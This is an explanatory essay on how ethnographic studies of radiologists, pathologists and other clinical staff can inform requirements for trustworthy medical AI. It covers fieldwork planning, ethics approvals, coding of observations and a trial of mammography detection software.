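# Using ethnographic studies of clinical decision-making to specify requirements for trustworthy medical AI

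## What ethnographers study in clinics and why developers use it

Ethnographers study people by spending time with them in their own setting and recording what they do and say. In hospitals, they sit beside radiologists, pathologists and cancer teams as these clinicians interpret scans and tissue samples and decide what to do about them. Developers of medical AI, and hospitals that buy it, use these studies to learn how clinicians reach and justify decisions, and to specify what a system must do before hospital staff should rely on it.

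*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes a radiologist reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with software that placed prompts on them to draw attention to suspicious areas. The radiologist dismissed a whole row of prompts on one image because they were "all on innocent things". Another prompt was on what the radiologist took for an artefact, a blemish from the imaging process, and the radiologist remarked that the software often marked these "along the edge of the film". The software didn't explain its prompts, so the radiologists had to work out the reasons themselves from what they remembered of its earlier behaviour.

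A user requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do, or how well, for particular people in a particular setting. One drawn from this scene might require that when a screening radiologist selects a prompt, the display shows how often prompts for that type of feature, in that region of the image, have proved correct on the screening centre's own cases. This follows a suggestion by Procter and colleagues to report accuracy by feature type and region, because region was one of the things the radiologists relied on. A tester can check the requirement by selecting a prompt near the edge of an image and comparing the displayed figure with the centre's audit. A system that showed only one overall accuracy figure would fail the test, and someone who had seen only that figure would have had little reason to ask for a breakdown.

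### Watching the work itself

Protocols and job descriptions set out how a task should be done. Work-as-done is how people carry it out in practice, and the two often differ in ways that matter to a designer. Procter and colleagues study work-as-done through ethnomethodologically informed ethnography, which describes the methods people use to get work done and make it understandable to each other, without imposing a theory first. The name comes from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded. In *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, Hughes, one of the sociologists who brought the approach into computing, describes the job as reporting in adequate detail how people go about doing what they take to be the things to be done.

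Other methods miss much of this. An accuracy test compares a system's output with the truth on a set of cases, but doesn't cover what clinicians do with the output. Procter and colleagues criticise a well-known 2020 experiment on AI in breast screening for this, because it found statistical improvements but examined little of radiologists' working practice. Surveys can miss the work itself. Hughes recalls that the sociology of work had plenty on morale, job satisfaction and union membership but very little on the work, an absence Garfinkel called the "missing what".

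Interviews can reveal part of how clinicians make diagnoses. Rouncefield, Procter and Tolmie (2022), in *Trust, Professional Vision and Diagnostic Work*, drew on interviews with pathologists, one of whom explained that he never cruises around a slide hoping to come across something. He arrives with a list of questions based on the type of biopsy and the patient's history, and he revises them if the tissue surprises him. He added that he and his colleagues were still trying to get this across to the computer scientists. But people can only describe what they notice themselves doing, and much of their skilled work seems too ordinary to them to mention. Procter and colleagues watched radiologists measure a feature with their fingers and compare it across two views of the breast, which few people would think to mention if asked how they read a mammogram.

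Pointing, questions and views are all part of what the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin called professional vision, which is the trained and shared way members of a profession see and classify what is in front of them. Because this way of seeing is shared, a pathologist expects other pathologists, including ones he has never met, to see the same slide in roughly the same terms, so he can be brief with them.

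### Accounts, and who they are for

An account is anything that makes an action understandable to others, such as a spoken reason, a note on a form or a report. Ethnomethodologists use "accountable" more broadly than in everyday speech, to cover both answering for an outcome and acting so that colleagues can see what one is doing and that it makes sense. Procter and colleagues sort accounts into formal, situated and natural ones.

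A formal account is a record meant to be read in any situation. Breast screening programmes need one when they use double reading, in which two readers examine the same image before the decision to recall the patient. In the British programme that Procter and colleagues studied, the radiographer and then each radiologist wrote comments on a single form. The completed form recorded what had happened, and anyone who later questioned the decision could consult it. The drawback of such a record is that nobody can adapt it to a particular reader's question.

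A situated account is an explanation fitted to one moment and listener. A speaker may give one to answer a question, to clear up a suspected misunderstanding before anyone asks, or while carrying out a task, as the radiologist did while dismissing the row of prompts. Situated accounts are common in multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings, also called tumour boards in cancer care, where several specialties regularly agree a patient's diagnosis or treatment. When a clinician questions a figure in the pathology report, for example, the pathologist elaborates for the people in the room. If the clinician still looks lost, the pathologist tries again in other words, which ethnomethodologists call repair. The person explaining has to notice that somebody needs an explanation, understand the local situation and know how to fit the explanation to it. Procter and colleagues identify these demands as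 the difficulty for AI design.

A natural account is an action that colleagues understand without explanation. One of the pathologists whom Rouncefield and colleagues interviewed gave an example. Surgeons burn blood vessels to limit bleeding, and the heat leaves cell nuclei at the edge of the specimen dark and distorted. A junior pathologist might worry about these nuclei, but an experienced one sees that they lie at the cut margin, knows that burning causes this appearance, and moves on without needing to explain the decision to a colleague with the same training.

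The same pathologist said that trainees write down every feature in their reports, while seniors leave most of that out of a straightforward case and include their reasoning when they found the decision hard, partly to indicate how sure they are. This is recipient design, the shaping of an account for the particular person who will receive it. If colleagues can read a long report as a sign of doubt, a tool that attaches an equally full explanation to every case removes that signal, even if each explanation is correct.

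### Good reasons for "bad" clinic records

Clinicians also have organisational accountability, which means acting so that colleagues and the institution can see that they made a decision properly. In the classic study of this, Garfinkel and Egon Bittner went through the files of a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s and found that the large majority lacked information that seemed important. The gaps were not due to careless searching. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), the German translation of Garfinkel's 1967 chapter on the study, describes how, after a first attempt, the researchers required coders to be sociology graduates and allowed them to draw inferences.

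Garfinkel concluded that he had been reading the files for the wrong purpose. They were poor as actuarial records, which an outsider could use to count and compare cases, but adequate as records of what he called a therapeutic contract between the clinic and the patient, provided that the reader belonged to the clinic. Such a reader knew and shared a history with the patient and the people who had written the notes, and knew how the clinic ran at the time and how its staff read files. Staff left gaps because they were following the clinic's procedures as they understood them, and they wrote for readers who could fill the gaps.

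In a similar case, Harper, O'Hara and colleagues studied how anaesthetists use a paper form to assess risk before an operation. Their paper, *Toward the Paperless Hospital?*, found that how medical professionals use documents in practice can conflict fundamentally with what the organisation wants from those documents. A developer who uses such a form as the specification for an electronic system, or as training data, gets only the part of the information that somebody needed to write down.

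Missing information can still disrupt care and put patients at risk. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* covers 1,161 patients, of whom 15% saw a doctor who lacked key information. Of that group, 32% had their care delayed or disrupted and 20% faced a risk of harm. In more than half of the cases, the doctor relied on the patient to supply what was missing. The causes included hospital mergers and temporary staff, conditions in which Garfinkel's competent insider is hardest to find. His argument holds where staff know each other and the place, so it doesn't extend to a locum on a first morning or to a machine.

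Outside demands on clinical records have since grown. *Good organizational reasons for better medical records* (2020), whose title plays on Garfinkel's, describes a new occupation, the clinical documentation integrity specialist, who works to make clinical notes more detailed and accurate for administrative datasets. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 review, lists machine learning among the uses that gaps in records put at risk. Modern notes therefore serve both clinical colleagues and people who use the records as data. Procter and colleagues found a similar mix of readers for the screening form, which one radiologist wrote for another but which people making later inquiries could also read.

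### Trust as shared expectation

Garfinkel's view of records rests on his view of trust. Most social scientists treat trust as an attitude or a calculation. The sociologist James Coleman treated it as a bet, in which a person trusts when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, *G* is the gain if they do and *L* is the loss if they don't. An AI system's accuracy figure can serve as an estimate of *p*.

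Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel’s Notion of Trust*, objects that Coleman never looks at how anyone arrives at such an estimate. For Garfinkel, trust comes before any estimate, as a background condition of understandable action. The parties assume that they are engaged in the same practice, that each is competent in it and performing competently, and that the others assume this too. People rarely notice this condition until it fails, so Garfinkel disrupted it deliberately. In work published in 1963, he had students play noughts and crosses and write a nought on a line instead of in a box. Other students responded to a friend's mention of a flat tyre by asking what the friend meant by a flat tyre. Moves like these threaten people's sense of what is going on. Watson contrasts them with a man hitting the ball hard at a female opponent in club mixed doubles, which goes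 against preferred play but leaves no doubt that they are playing tennis.

The same distinction applies in reading rooms. A radiologist who recalls more women than her colleagues do may be overcautious, and they can argue with her about it. If she kept mistaking specks of dust on the film for calcium deposits, and saw nothing there to discuss, they would wonder whether she was reading mammograms at all. Prompts on artefacts are errors of this second kind. The kind of error matters as well as the number, and clinicians tell the kinds apart using the professional vision that Coleman's formula takes for granted.

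Gonzalez Martinez and Mlynar (2019) treat trust as continuous practical work, done in real time and closely tied to the way people make their actions accountable. If trust works this way, ethnographers can observe it by looking for the points at which a clinician stops to ask for a reason and the points at which nobody needs one.

On a strict reading of Garfinkel, AI software cannot be a party to trust of this kind, because it expects nothing of the radiologist and makes no commitment to the practice. Procter and colleagues partly accept this. They call natural accountability the ideal that ultimately underpins trust between people, but think an AI system is unlikely to be able to take the other person's place in it. They propose studying what clinicians take for granted closely enough to build some of it into the system, and treating the system's output as material for the clinician's own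 account, since the clinician has to justify the decision. This seems the sounder half of their argument, because it requires nothing mysterious of the software.

Trustworthy AI gives the people who depend on it good grounds for relying on it and for setting it aside where it is weak. Much technical work towards this goal consists of explanation methods. A global explanation describes how an AI system behaves overall, for example through validation results that count correct and incorrect classifications. A local explanation concerns one particular output, such as a saliency map highlighting the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Procter and colleagues pair global explanations with formal accounts and local ones with situated accounts.

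The pairing is helpful, though its second half is imprecise. A saliency map is specific to the case but not to the person looking at it, so a surgeon and a radiologist get the same picture. They suggest offering several kinds of explanation for users to choose from and combine, which leaves users to tailor the explanations themselves.

### How ethnography entered system design

Designers first took an interest in such studies outside medicine. Hughes starts his history with *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) by Lucy Suchman, who had studied under Garfinkel and worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. Her book treats plans as resources that people use while acting rather than instructions that determine what they do. In Britain, Hughes and colleagues at Lancaster and Manchester began a study of air traffic control in 1987. Psychologists had been trying to describe controllers' mental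 models in order to automate parts of the task, and this approach had produced aids such as conflict alerts. Controllers refused to use them, which long puzzled the scientists involved.

The fieldworkers found that much of the work was collaborative. Everyone around a control desk could quickly take in the radar, the paper flight strips and the radio traffic, and they looked out for each other in ways that no job description mentioned. Controllers worked through a sequence of practical tasks, making time to deal with the troublesome aircraft, rather than carrying out a plan as the mental-model account would suggest.

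Tom Rodden, a computer scientist, heard a paper on the study and told the sociologists that they were doing computer-supported cooperative work, then a new field that studied how groups use computers together. The sociologists did a second study with computer scientists who wanted to use the findings in design. According to Hughes, these partners were not interested in sociological theory and wanted to know what was happening when controllers did their job.

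Turning that knowledge into a system proved harder. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1993), in *From ethnographic record to system design*, addressed the problem through their own interdisciplinary project. Because most reported experience came from long studies of small, self-contained workplaces, Hughes, King and colleagues (1994) reviewed several projects and described different ways of using ethnography to inform design, with the benefits and problems of each. Anderson (1994) thought that conventional assumptions about how design should view the world had led many people in the field to confuse ethnography with prescription. He also discussed a complaint by Hughes and King that much of this work was "promissory". Some years later, Hughes conceded that ethnography had not transformed design and was still used mostly in research.

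### What a developer gets from a study

The most dependable product of an ethnographic study is a map of the work, showing who does what and in which order, which documents they use, and whom each of them has to satisfy. The map need not be a diagram. Hughes remembers that software engineers wanted diagrams, ethnographers wrote prose, and each had trouble with the other's medium. For an MDT meeting, the map would include who speaks when and which form the clinician fills in while the pathologist is talking, because a new display has to compete with the talk and the form for attention.

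A developer can use the map to look for places where AI would help. Procter and colleagues mention a team that chose MDT meetings as the best site for a tool to support decisions about artificial hearts. The map can also give a developer a reason not to build a tool, and Hughes notes in passing that "not all things require technological solutions". The screening prototype's designers meant it to replace the first of the two readers. Procter and colleagues judged this unworkable because a first reader's notes save the second reader effort, whereas unexplained prompts can add to it.

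Writing requirements is the last step and takes the most interpretation. Researchers disagree about whether ethnographers should write them at all. Hughes doubts that fieldwork can give definite solutions to design problems and claims only that it leaves the design better informed. He bases this claim on long experience and does not compare systems built with and without fieldwork.

An ethnographic study can influence more decisions about a system if it starts early. Hughes thinks ethnographers should ideally start before anyone has settled anything, but expects that they seldom will. He and his colleagues studied HOLMES, a British police system for managing the information in large inquiries. The early version had many problems, but it had cost £8 million, and Hughes says that at that price one knew it could not "fail". A fieldworker who arrives at that stage can still recommend changes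 to the screens, but it is too late to advise against building the system.

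## Planning the fieldwork and recording what happens

Starting early also gives researchers the widest choice of settings. Planning begins with the settings, because they determine which approvals a researcher needs, which in turn determine what the researcher may see and write down.

### Choosing settings along the patient's path

Between a first test and treatment, a patient's case passes through several departments, and each department's decision becomes evidence for the next. A practical way to start is to trace that path on paper, marking each point where someone chooses what happens next and the form, image or message that communicates that choice. The studies that Procter and colleagues drew on cover the breast cancer pathway in this way, including mammogram reading, MDT meetings and a trial of decision-support software.

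Following the path helps most when a document passes from one person or team to another. A developer who knew only the pathology laboratory might specify a system that drafts reports, and never learn that pathologists add part of the explanation later, at the multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting.

Few teams can spend long at every site, so most have to choose between studying one site in depth and covering several. Researchers who spent over two years in one Dutch pathology department became familiar enough for staff to talk to them freely, but accepted that they couldn't compare it with other departments. By contrast, *The ‘weekend effect’ in acute medicine*, a protocol for studying weekend care, provides for fieldwork at 20 hospital sites. Studying one site in depth suits a hospital that wants a tool for a particular department. A company that plans to sell the same tool widely needs to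 study at least two contrasting sites, because it can't tell from one site whether a practice is a local habit or a feature of the job.

### Approval, access and consent

A researcher normally needs a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee, permission from the hospital and consent from the staff. The rules differ between countries, and those for England and Wales are a useful example because the authorities there publish their reasoning.

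A researcher from outside the care team who sits in an MDT meeting hears confidential details about patients who aren't in the room. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 provides a legal route for using such information without consent, and the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises the Health Research Authority on research applications. In the group's *Precedent Set Minutes 19 May 2023* (2023), members accepted that asking patients for consent beforehand was not practicable for a study of staff meetings, because nobody could predict which patients the staff would discuss. The researchers would also keep no identifying details with which to trace patients afterwards.

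The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *Minutes of the meeting of the Precedent Set Review Sub Committee* (2023) describe another application, from a researcher who planned to visit a Parkinson's disease service in Bristol about 12 times and attend 15 to 18 of its weekly online MDT meetings over nine months. The researcher would take handwritten notes or dictate voice notes, leave out anything that identified a patient, and make no recording of the meetings. Only the meetings needed section 251 support, since patients would consent to interviews and to observation of their consultations. A poster and a leaflet would tell patients about the study and how to opt out. The members asked for both to explain why the researcher needed section 251 support, and they would not issue it until an ethics committee had given a favourable opinion.

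This may take more time than a development schedule allows. According to the *Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG)* help page on IRAS, the UK's online application system for health research, applicants can expect a decision within 30 days by the shorter "precedent set" route and within 60 days if the full group considers the case. They must explain why no practicable alternative exists, and report every year while the support lasts. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own committees. In *Data protection, information governance*, Lee (2021) raised the possibility that such rules will erode ethnographic research in health care, and pointed out that other European approval processes may interpret the same data protection law differently.

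The need for staff consent can also limit what an ethnographer records. Vougioukalou, Boaz and colleagues point out that hospital observation requires each member of staff, patient or relative to consent formally and individually, which makes it rather different from observation in a community. If a locum who hasn't signed a form gives an opinion in a reading room, the ethnographer has to stop writing, even though that opinion may be what the study most needs. Asking everyone on the rota for consent in advance, including temporary staff, reduces the problem.

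Fieldwork plans need to account for screens. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied the desk where a clinician and an allocator decide when to send specialist critical care teams to emergencies across Wales. The study's approval allowed the researcher to observe only from places where he could not read the screens. From one position he could see the staff's paper notes. He spent most of the time in another, facing the pair, where he could not see the notes but could see where each of them was looking.

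As a result, he learned nothing from these sessions about how staff used the on-screen call list, which is what a software developer would most want to see. He partly filled this gap with anonymised call lists and the service's training environment. In an imaging study, a researcher could similarly observe work on the real reading list from a distance, then watch a radiologist read anonymised cases.

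Photographs raise the same difficulty. Wilson and colleagues used generative AI to turn their photographs into sketches in which nobody could be identified. A team that does the same should check that its approval covers sending the originals to an outside service.

### Whom to watch, and on which shifts

Project sponsors tend to offer access to senior people, who are often the wrong people to start with. In *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) studied a Canadian hospital that was developing an AI system to schedule operations. Surgeons and project sponsors defined the task in the design meetings, and one surgeon said of the scheduling clerks, "They just fill the slots." The researchers shadowed the clerks for 22 sessions and found them exercising judgement that the design left out.

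A better way to choose is to list everyone who handles the document or image before the decision, whatever their rank, and to watch at least one person in each role. Trainees are worth including because they tend to spell out what their seniors leave unsaid. In a study of two UK histopathology laboratories piloting an AI tool for prostate biopsies, three of the 11 pathologists were trainees. Patients may also belong on the list. For *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016) observed 35 MDT meetings, attended 37 clinics, and interviewed 20 patients and nine staff.

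Shifts differ as much as people do, so the fieldwork plan should cover a range of them. Wilson and colleagues covered three day shifts and two night shifts for their structured observation, and in the earlier fieldwork the researcher sat in on five shift handovers. Handovers are especially useful to observe because the outgoing staff have to say aloud what they have been keeping in their heads. The plan should also include weekends, holidays and understaffed hours, since an AI system will run through all of them.

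### Short visits or long immersion

In traditional ethnography, a lone researcher spends a long period in one place, earns people's trust and lets the themes emerge. Focused or rapid ethnography starts with a narrower question, takes less time and often involves a team. Hospitals like the faster approach because they get the findings in time to use them.

Rapid ethnography has fairly well-known weaknesses. According to *Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (2022), critics of the early rapid approaches complained that researchers relied too heavily on structured field guides, which left little room for unexpected findings, and that their analyses lacked theory. In *Quick and dirty?* (2017), Vindrola-Padros and Vindrola-Padros reviewed 26 articles on rapid ethnographies in health care. They thought the findings could inform policy and practice, but found that researchers described their methods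 poorly, especially their data analysis, and seldom reflected on how they themselves had shaped the results.

A team can cover more sites in the time available, but its members have to coordinate their work. For *How do frontline staff use patient experience data for service improvement?*, three ethnographers covered six English hospitals in a year. None of them knew all the sites in detail, so they had to plan regular contact, coordinate what they collected and analyse it together. A short visit also leaves little time to build trust. In *Building trusting relationships with staff members of nursing homes*, researchers credited over 25 years of collaboration with the homes for making brief fieldwork possible, because managers and staff were already used to having researchers around. A company arriving for the first time has no such relationship with the staff.

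The fieldwork for *User experience design methodologies for developing a tele-round platform* was very short. A designer made two five-hour visits to intensive care units in two Brazilian hospitals, chosen for convenience. That was enough to record the number of beds, who was on the team, how they ran the ward round and whether they used a checklist. Five hours is probably too short to notice how a nurse signals that a plan won't work.

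The table compares five larger studies: the Welsh, Canadian and histopathology studies, *Potential Applications of Machine Learning at Multidisciplinary Medical Team Meetings* (Kane, Su and Luz, 2019), and *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026), a study of the early introduction of AI software for brain MRI.

| Setting | Watching | Talking | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh ambulance dispatch | Over 50 hours of immersion, then 22 hours of structured observation | About 50 hours of discussions | Procedures, training material, anonymised call lists |
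| Two UK histopathology laboratories | Ten observations (11 pathologists) | 16 interviews of about 90 minutes | Notes from meetings about the AI tool |
| Eight MDTs in one teaching hospital | 28 hours of video, plus fieldwork | Several hours of interviews | 190 questionnaires |
| Canadian operating-room scheduling | 82 hours of shadowing, 27.5 hours in meetings | 56 interviews (35.4 hours) | 20 documents (478 pages) |
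| Danish brain MRI, 2019–2024 | About 60 hours | Six interviews, three workshops | More than 30 documents |

The totals are a rough guide at best. An hour of video is more useful than an hour of live observation because a researcher can replay it. The Danish project counts as rapid ethnography, but it ran for five years, long enough for the researchers to see the hospital reorganise. The histopathology researchers spent about 24 hours interviewing and probably no more than 20 observing, so their material is likely stronger on what pathologists say about their work than on what they do with a slide.

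A sensible compromise for a team that has to produce requirements is to have one person stay at one site until they understand the work, then send several people on short visits to other sites to look for differences. The visitors can compare what they see with what the first person learned.

### Combining observation, interviews, documents and video

Interviews and observation each reveal things the other misses. Researchers studying a Dutch pathology department carried out 24 interviews about digital tools and AI before they visited. Once there, they found that technicians and pathologists had been dictating into AI-supported headsets for years. No interviewee had mentioned the headsets, which had become too ordinary to count as AI. Observation, however, can't reveal what a silent pathologist is considering. For that, an interview soon after the session, about one case that the researcher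 and the pathologist both remember, works better than a general one.

Documents are useful mainly for comparison. Wilson and colleagues used operating procedures and training materials to learn the vocabulary and orient themselves, and treated them as secondary evidence. Bhardwaj and Faraj read the project's process maps, prioritisation rules and data schemas, which let them compare the developers' picture of scheduling with what the clerks did.

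Video captures gestures, glances and overlapping talk that a note-taker can't, so it suits MDT meetings and any work with images. Staff refuse it more often than any other method. In the Dutch department, several people who had agreed to interviews and observation declined to be filmed. Recordings also contain confidential material that somebody must protect. Kane and colleagues developed ways to index recordings of MDT meetings using acoustic features and patterns of who was speaking, which avoided written transcripts.

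Where the approval rules out recording, the notes are the only record. *We all want to succeed, but we've also got to be realistic*, a study of the committees that oversee clinical trials, includes an observation schedule that would suit an MDT meeting with little change. The observer draws the room, notes who arrives when and what they talk about beforehand, and then records who opens the meeting, how the chair handles disagreement and what information people use. Nielsen and colleagues wrote their notes on the spot and expanded them immediately after each visit. This is tedious, and a two-hour session takes up most of a day, but by the next morning a scribbled half-sentence may mean nothing to the person who wrote it.

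### The observer's effect on the work

People behave differently when someone is writing about them. The effect is probably weakest when staff are busy, since a dispatcher with a caller on the line has little attention for impressing a visitor, and it fades as they get used to the observer. The Welsh researcher had spent over 50 hours around the desk before any counting began. A simple precaution is to log every remark staff make to or about the observer. If such remarks are still frequent after several visits, the notes describe how staff behave around a visitor, not how they usually behave.

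Observers also affect their own notes, especially when they have a stake in the product. In the Danish project, the first author was employed by the software's developer and worked as a project manager while doing her doctoral research. Her position got her into meetings on both sides but also gave her a reason to see the software's problems as solvable. To counter this, she kept systematic notes, wrote memos on her own reasoning and checked her observations against interviews and documents. A hospital that relies on such a study would still do well to have someone without a stake in the product read a sample of the notes.

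### Coding the notes: the dispatch study

Coding means attaching short labels to passages in the notes so that researchers can compare similar events. Some teams do this entirely by reading and discussion. In the histopathology study, three researchers read the field notes and interview transcripts and discussed their interpretations until they agreed on themes. Wilson and colleagues also produced numerical data, and they describe their method in unusual detail.

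They spent the first five of their 22 hours developing the codes. In the first hour the researcher coded openly, making up labels as events occurred. He used the constant comparative method, which the sociologist Barney Glaser described in 1965. In this method, a researcher tests new ideas immediately by comparing each new event with earlier ones under the same or a contrasting label. He started with labels for the channel, such as telephone, radio or face-to-face speech. He soon found that most of the interaction was between the two people at the desk, so by the end of the hour he was mainly coding the different forms of that interaction, with separate codes for contact with the outside world.

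He then checked whether his counts would measure what they were supposed to. The team was interested in situational awareness, which here means the pair's shared picture of the whole call list and of which teams were free. Nobody can see awareness, so they needed a stand-in:

1. They wanted to measure how much interaction concerned situational awareness.
2. They planned to record exchanges about the call list in general or about resources.
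3. The researcher could actually record exchanges that did not identify a particular call.
4. The resulting measure was a count of those exchanges.

Errors can occur at each step. The researcher's method was weakest when both staff were listening to the same emergency call. One might comment on the patient without saying which case it was, and he would wrongly count this as general awareness. He found that this rarely happened. The two wore separate headsets, so they made a point of asking each other whether they were on the same call. Any team that counts observations can do a similar check by asking what else could be given the same label.

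He spent another hour on axial coding, which means sorting codes into broader classes and finer subclasses. He separated updates that a colleague had asked for from those that people volunteered. He spent a last hour searching for cases that didn't fit and checking earlier discussion notes. Once the codes were settled, he observed for 17 more hours.

The full scheme had 27 codes. Some of the finer ones didn't work across all the shifts, so Wilson and colleagues merged the codes into 15 types in six groups. The largest group, situational awareness updates, averaged 13.6 an hour, and communication with people outside the desk averaged 8.4. Talk about specific calls, other talk within the desk, talk unrelated to the task and professional advice made up the rest. The pair averaged 30.6 interactions an hour, about one every two minutes.

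That average is the simple mean of four shift rates, which were 42.9 and 35.4 an hour by day and 22.8 and 21.3 by night. The missing fifth shift is presumably the one on which the codes were still changing. It's hard to tell from these rates whether nights are calmer, because on those nights the two staff were working from different places and the researcher watched only the busier early part of the shift. One person did the recording, and the paper has no figure for how far a second observer would have agreed with him.

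Merging the codes into 15 types also hid a difference between shifts. When Wilson and colleagues went back to the original codes for the busiest hour of two shifts, they found 14 requested and four volunteered updates in the first, and two requested and 20 volunteered in the second. The same experienced allocator was on duty both times, with a different colleague. It's therefore worth storing the detailed codes even when the report uses the broad ones.

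Counting fits a little awkwardly with ethnomethodologically informed ethnography, because somebody has to supply the categories. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the observer drew the distinction between requested and volunteered updates. They argue, reasonably, that the codes came from long familiarity with the desk. Someone using the same coding sheet on a first visit would produce equally neat numbers that meant much less.

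### Checking with staff and deciding when to stop

Staff can correct a researcher's misreading in seconds if asked. The manager of the Welsh desk was on hand for most of the five-hour coding session, and the researcher also talked with staff away from the desk, when they had time to explain what he had seen. But a manager may describe how the work ought to be done, so the researcher should also ask the person who did it. Nielsen and colleagues went further and held three workshops of 60 to 90 minutes in which clinicians, managers and the company reviewed the observations together.

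Agreement in a workshop is weaker evidence than it looks, because junior staff may not contradict a consultant in front of the company. Disagreement is worth recording separately. If radiologists deny skipping a field on the form, but the researcher watched them skip it nine times, they may be embarrassed about it or may not regard it as skipping.

Researchers cannot use a fixed number of hours to decide when to stop observing. Wilson and colleagues call their own ethnography neither complex nor particularly extensive, and argue that the time is sufficient once the observer is embedded in the staff's daily practices. They borrow the phrase "a mundane competence" for the aim, which is to follow the work roughly as a colleague would. To test for this competence, researchers can check whether they can predict what staff will do next with an ordinary case and explain a surprising one in terms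 that staff accept. Recent visits should have included inconvenient shifts as well as convenient ones, and produced no new kind of problem. Codes that have stopped changing are poor evidence on their own, because the two dispatch pairs would have looked much alike under the merged codes.

### How poor recording shows itself

A hospital or developer that commissions a study can judge its quality from a few pages of the notes, with identifying details removed. The most common fault is paraphrasing the procedure. "The radiologist reviewed the prompts and reached a decision in line with protocol" could have been written without observing the radiologist at all. Useful notes record the reasons people give in passing, such as the one the radiologist gave when dismissing the row of prompts. A quick test is to compare the notes with the written protocol and strike out whatever appears in both, which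 may leave very little.

Counting the quoted speakers by role also takes a few minutes. If the quotations come only from consultants and managers, the study has probably recorded how the work looks to senior staff, as the Canadian design meetings did. The study should also give dates, times and shifts, because readers need to know whether the researcher ever came at night to judge what the notes leave out.

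The most revealing gap in field notes is a lack of problems. Bhardwaj and Faraj often began their analysis from episodes that staff had flagged as a breakdown, a mismatch or a source of discomfort, and Nielsen and colleagues coded for moments when the new software forced people to negotiate or adjust. Such moments happen daily in hospitals, as when someone can't find the earlier scan or the form has no box for what happened. If two weeks of notes from a ward contain none, the staff were probably on their best behaviour or the observer tidied up the notes afterwards.

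## How radiologists read images and respond to software marks

Radiologists face small difficulties throughout the day, such as a speck that could be calcium or dust, or a shadow that appears in only one of the two views of the breast. The fieldwork that Procter and colleagues draw on began with how radiologists deal with these. In *Performance management in breast screening*, Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002) first studied ordinary reading at several British screening centres to learn what a computer aid for detecting cancer would have to do. They found that readers had developed ways of working together that helped keep everyone's performance acceptable. Soon afterwards the group watched radiologists use such an aid in a clinical trial.

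### Taking a mammogram apart

The radiographer X-rays each breast from above and at an angle. Each picture flattens the breast, so strands of normal tissue at different depths can overlap and look like a lump. A radiologist who notices a suspicious patch in one view looks for it in the other, where a real lump should still be visible but overlapping tissue usually separates. The radiologist uses a magnifying glass for very small features.

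Procter and colleagues call this process "undressing" or "picking apart" a feature. With calcium deposits, for example, the radiologist considers the size, shape, number and distribution of the flecks, and also has to rule out lookalikes such as calcified arteries, dust and talcum powder. Large, coarse, round flecks with smooth edges are usually harmless and easy to see. The flecks that accompany cancer tend to be tiny, and dense tissue can hide them.

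A tumour can also appear as a bright patch with a blurred edge, as lines radiating from a centre, or as tissue pulled out of its usual shape. Sometimes the only sign is a difference between the left and right breasts, which radiologists can see only by comparing images of both.

Radiologists also judge a feature by where it lies and what is near it. In a 2010 study that Procter and colleagues cite, Roger Slack and his co-authors used the term "topologies of suspicion" to mean that a combination of odd features makes radiologists more suspicious than any one of them does. Procter and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who wrote about how police officers notice what is out of place on a familiar beat. Radiologists similarly know what normal tissue looks like in each part of the image, so they notice anything that doesn't fit.

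Professional vision includes a vocabulary as well as a way of looking. Radiologists describe a feature by its shape, density, outline and orientation, in an order that colleagues recognise, and they expect certain words to go together, such as "lesion" and "margin".

### What the screening form passes on

Radiologists in screening seldom meet the women whose images they read. The radiographer does, and fills in the first part of the form. Procter and colleagues give examples of radiographers' notes, which mention cysts, moles, and a pain in the left breast and arm that the woman's GP thought was muscular. Radiographers also recorded how the X-ray machine was set up and marked the position of features on a simple drawing of the breasts. These details can save radiologists work. For instance, a mole can cast a round shadow, which a radiologist who knows where the mole is can dismiss at once.

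The first radiologist then records whether to recall the woman and adds a comment, which can be brief because it is written for a fellow radiologist. One comment was just "new", from which a colleague can gather that the feature was missing from the earlier mammogram and is therefore more worrying. The second radiologist's comment attributed the finding to hormone replacement therapy, which can make breast tissue denser.

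Procter and colleagues describe double reading as two independent assessments and treat agreement between them as one reason to trust the result. But the second radiologist could see the first one's comment, which made the second reading easier and less independent than they suggest. A developer who wants to model double reading therefore needs to find out what the second reader sees, and when.

### The detection software and its trial

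The software in the trial is now two decades old. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, identify it as the R2 ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998. Mammograms were still on film, so the software worked from a digitised copy. Readers in the trial looked at the films on a viewer and at the prompts on a paper printout.

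The software could detect up to 90% of cancers, but in one study it produced an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, a reader would have to deal with about 2,000 prompts for every 1,000 women screened. Nearly all of them would be false, because fewer than ten in every 1,000 women who attend screening have cancer.

In the trial, 50 experienced readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or specificity (the share of normal cases that they did not recall).

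Alberdi and colleagues obtained the data and looked for the causes of this result. Without prompts, the readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong, about 25%. For 314 of those errors, the software had marked the cancer correctly. If the readers had acted on every correct prompt and made no new mistakes, their error rate would have fallen to about 14%. Instead, when they had prompts, they missed some cancers that the software had marked and some that they had caught without it.

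| Software's output for the cancer | Decisions that improved with prompts | Decisions that got worse with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 147 | 113 |
| Missed it or marked the wrong place | 73 | 89 |

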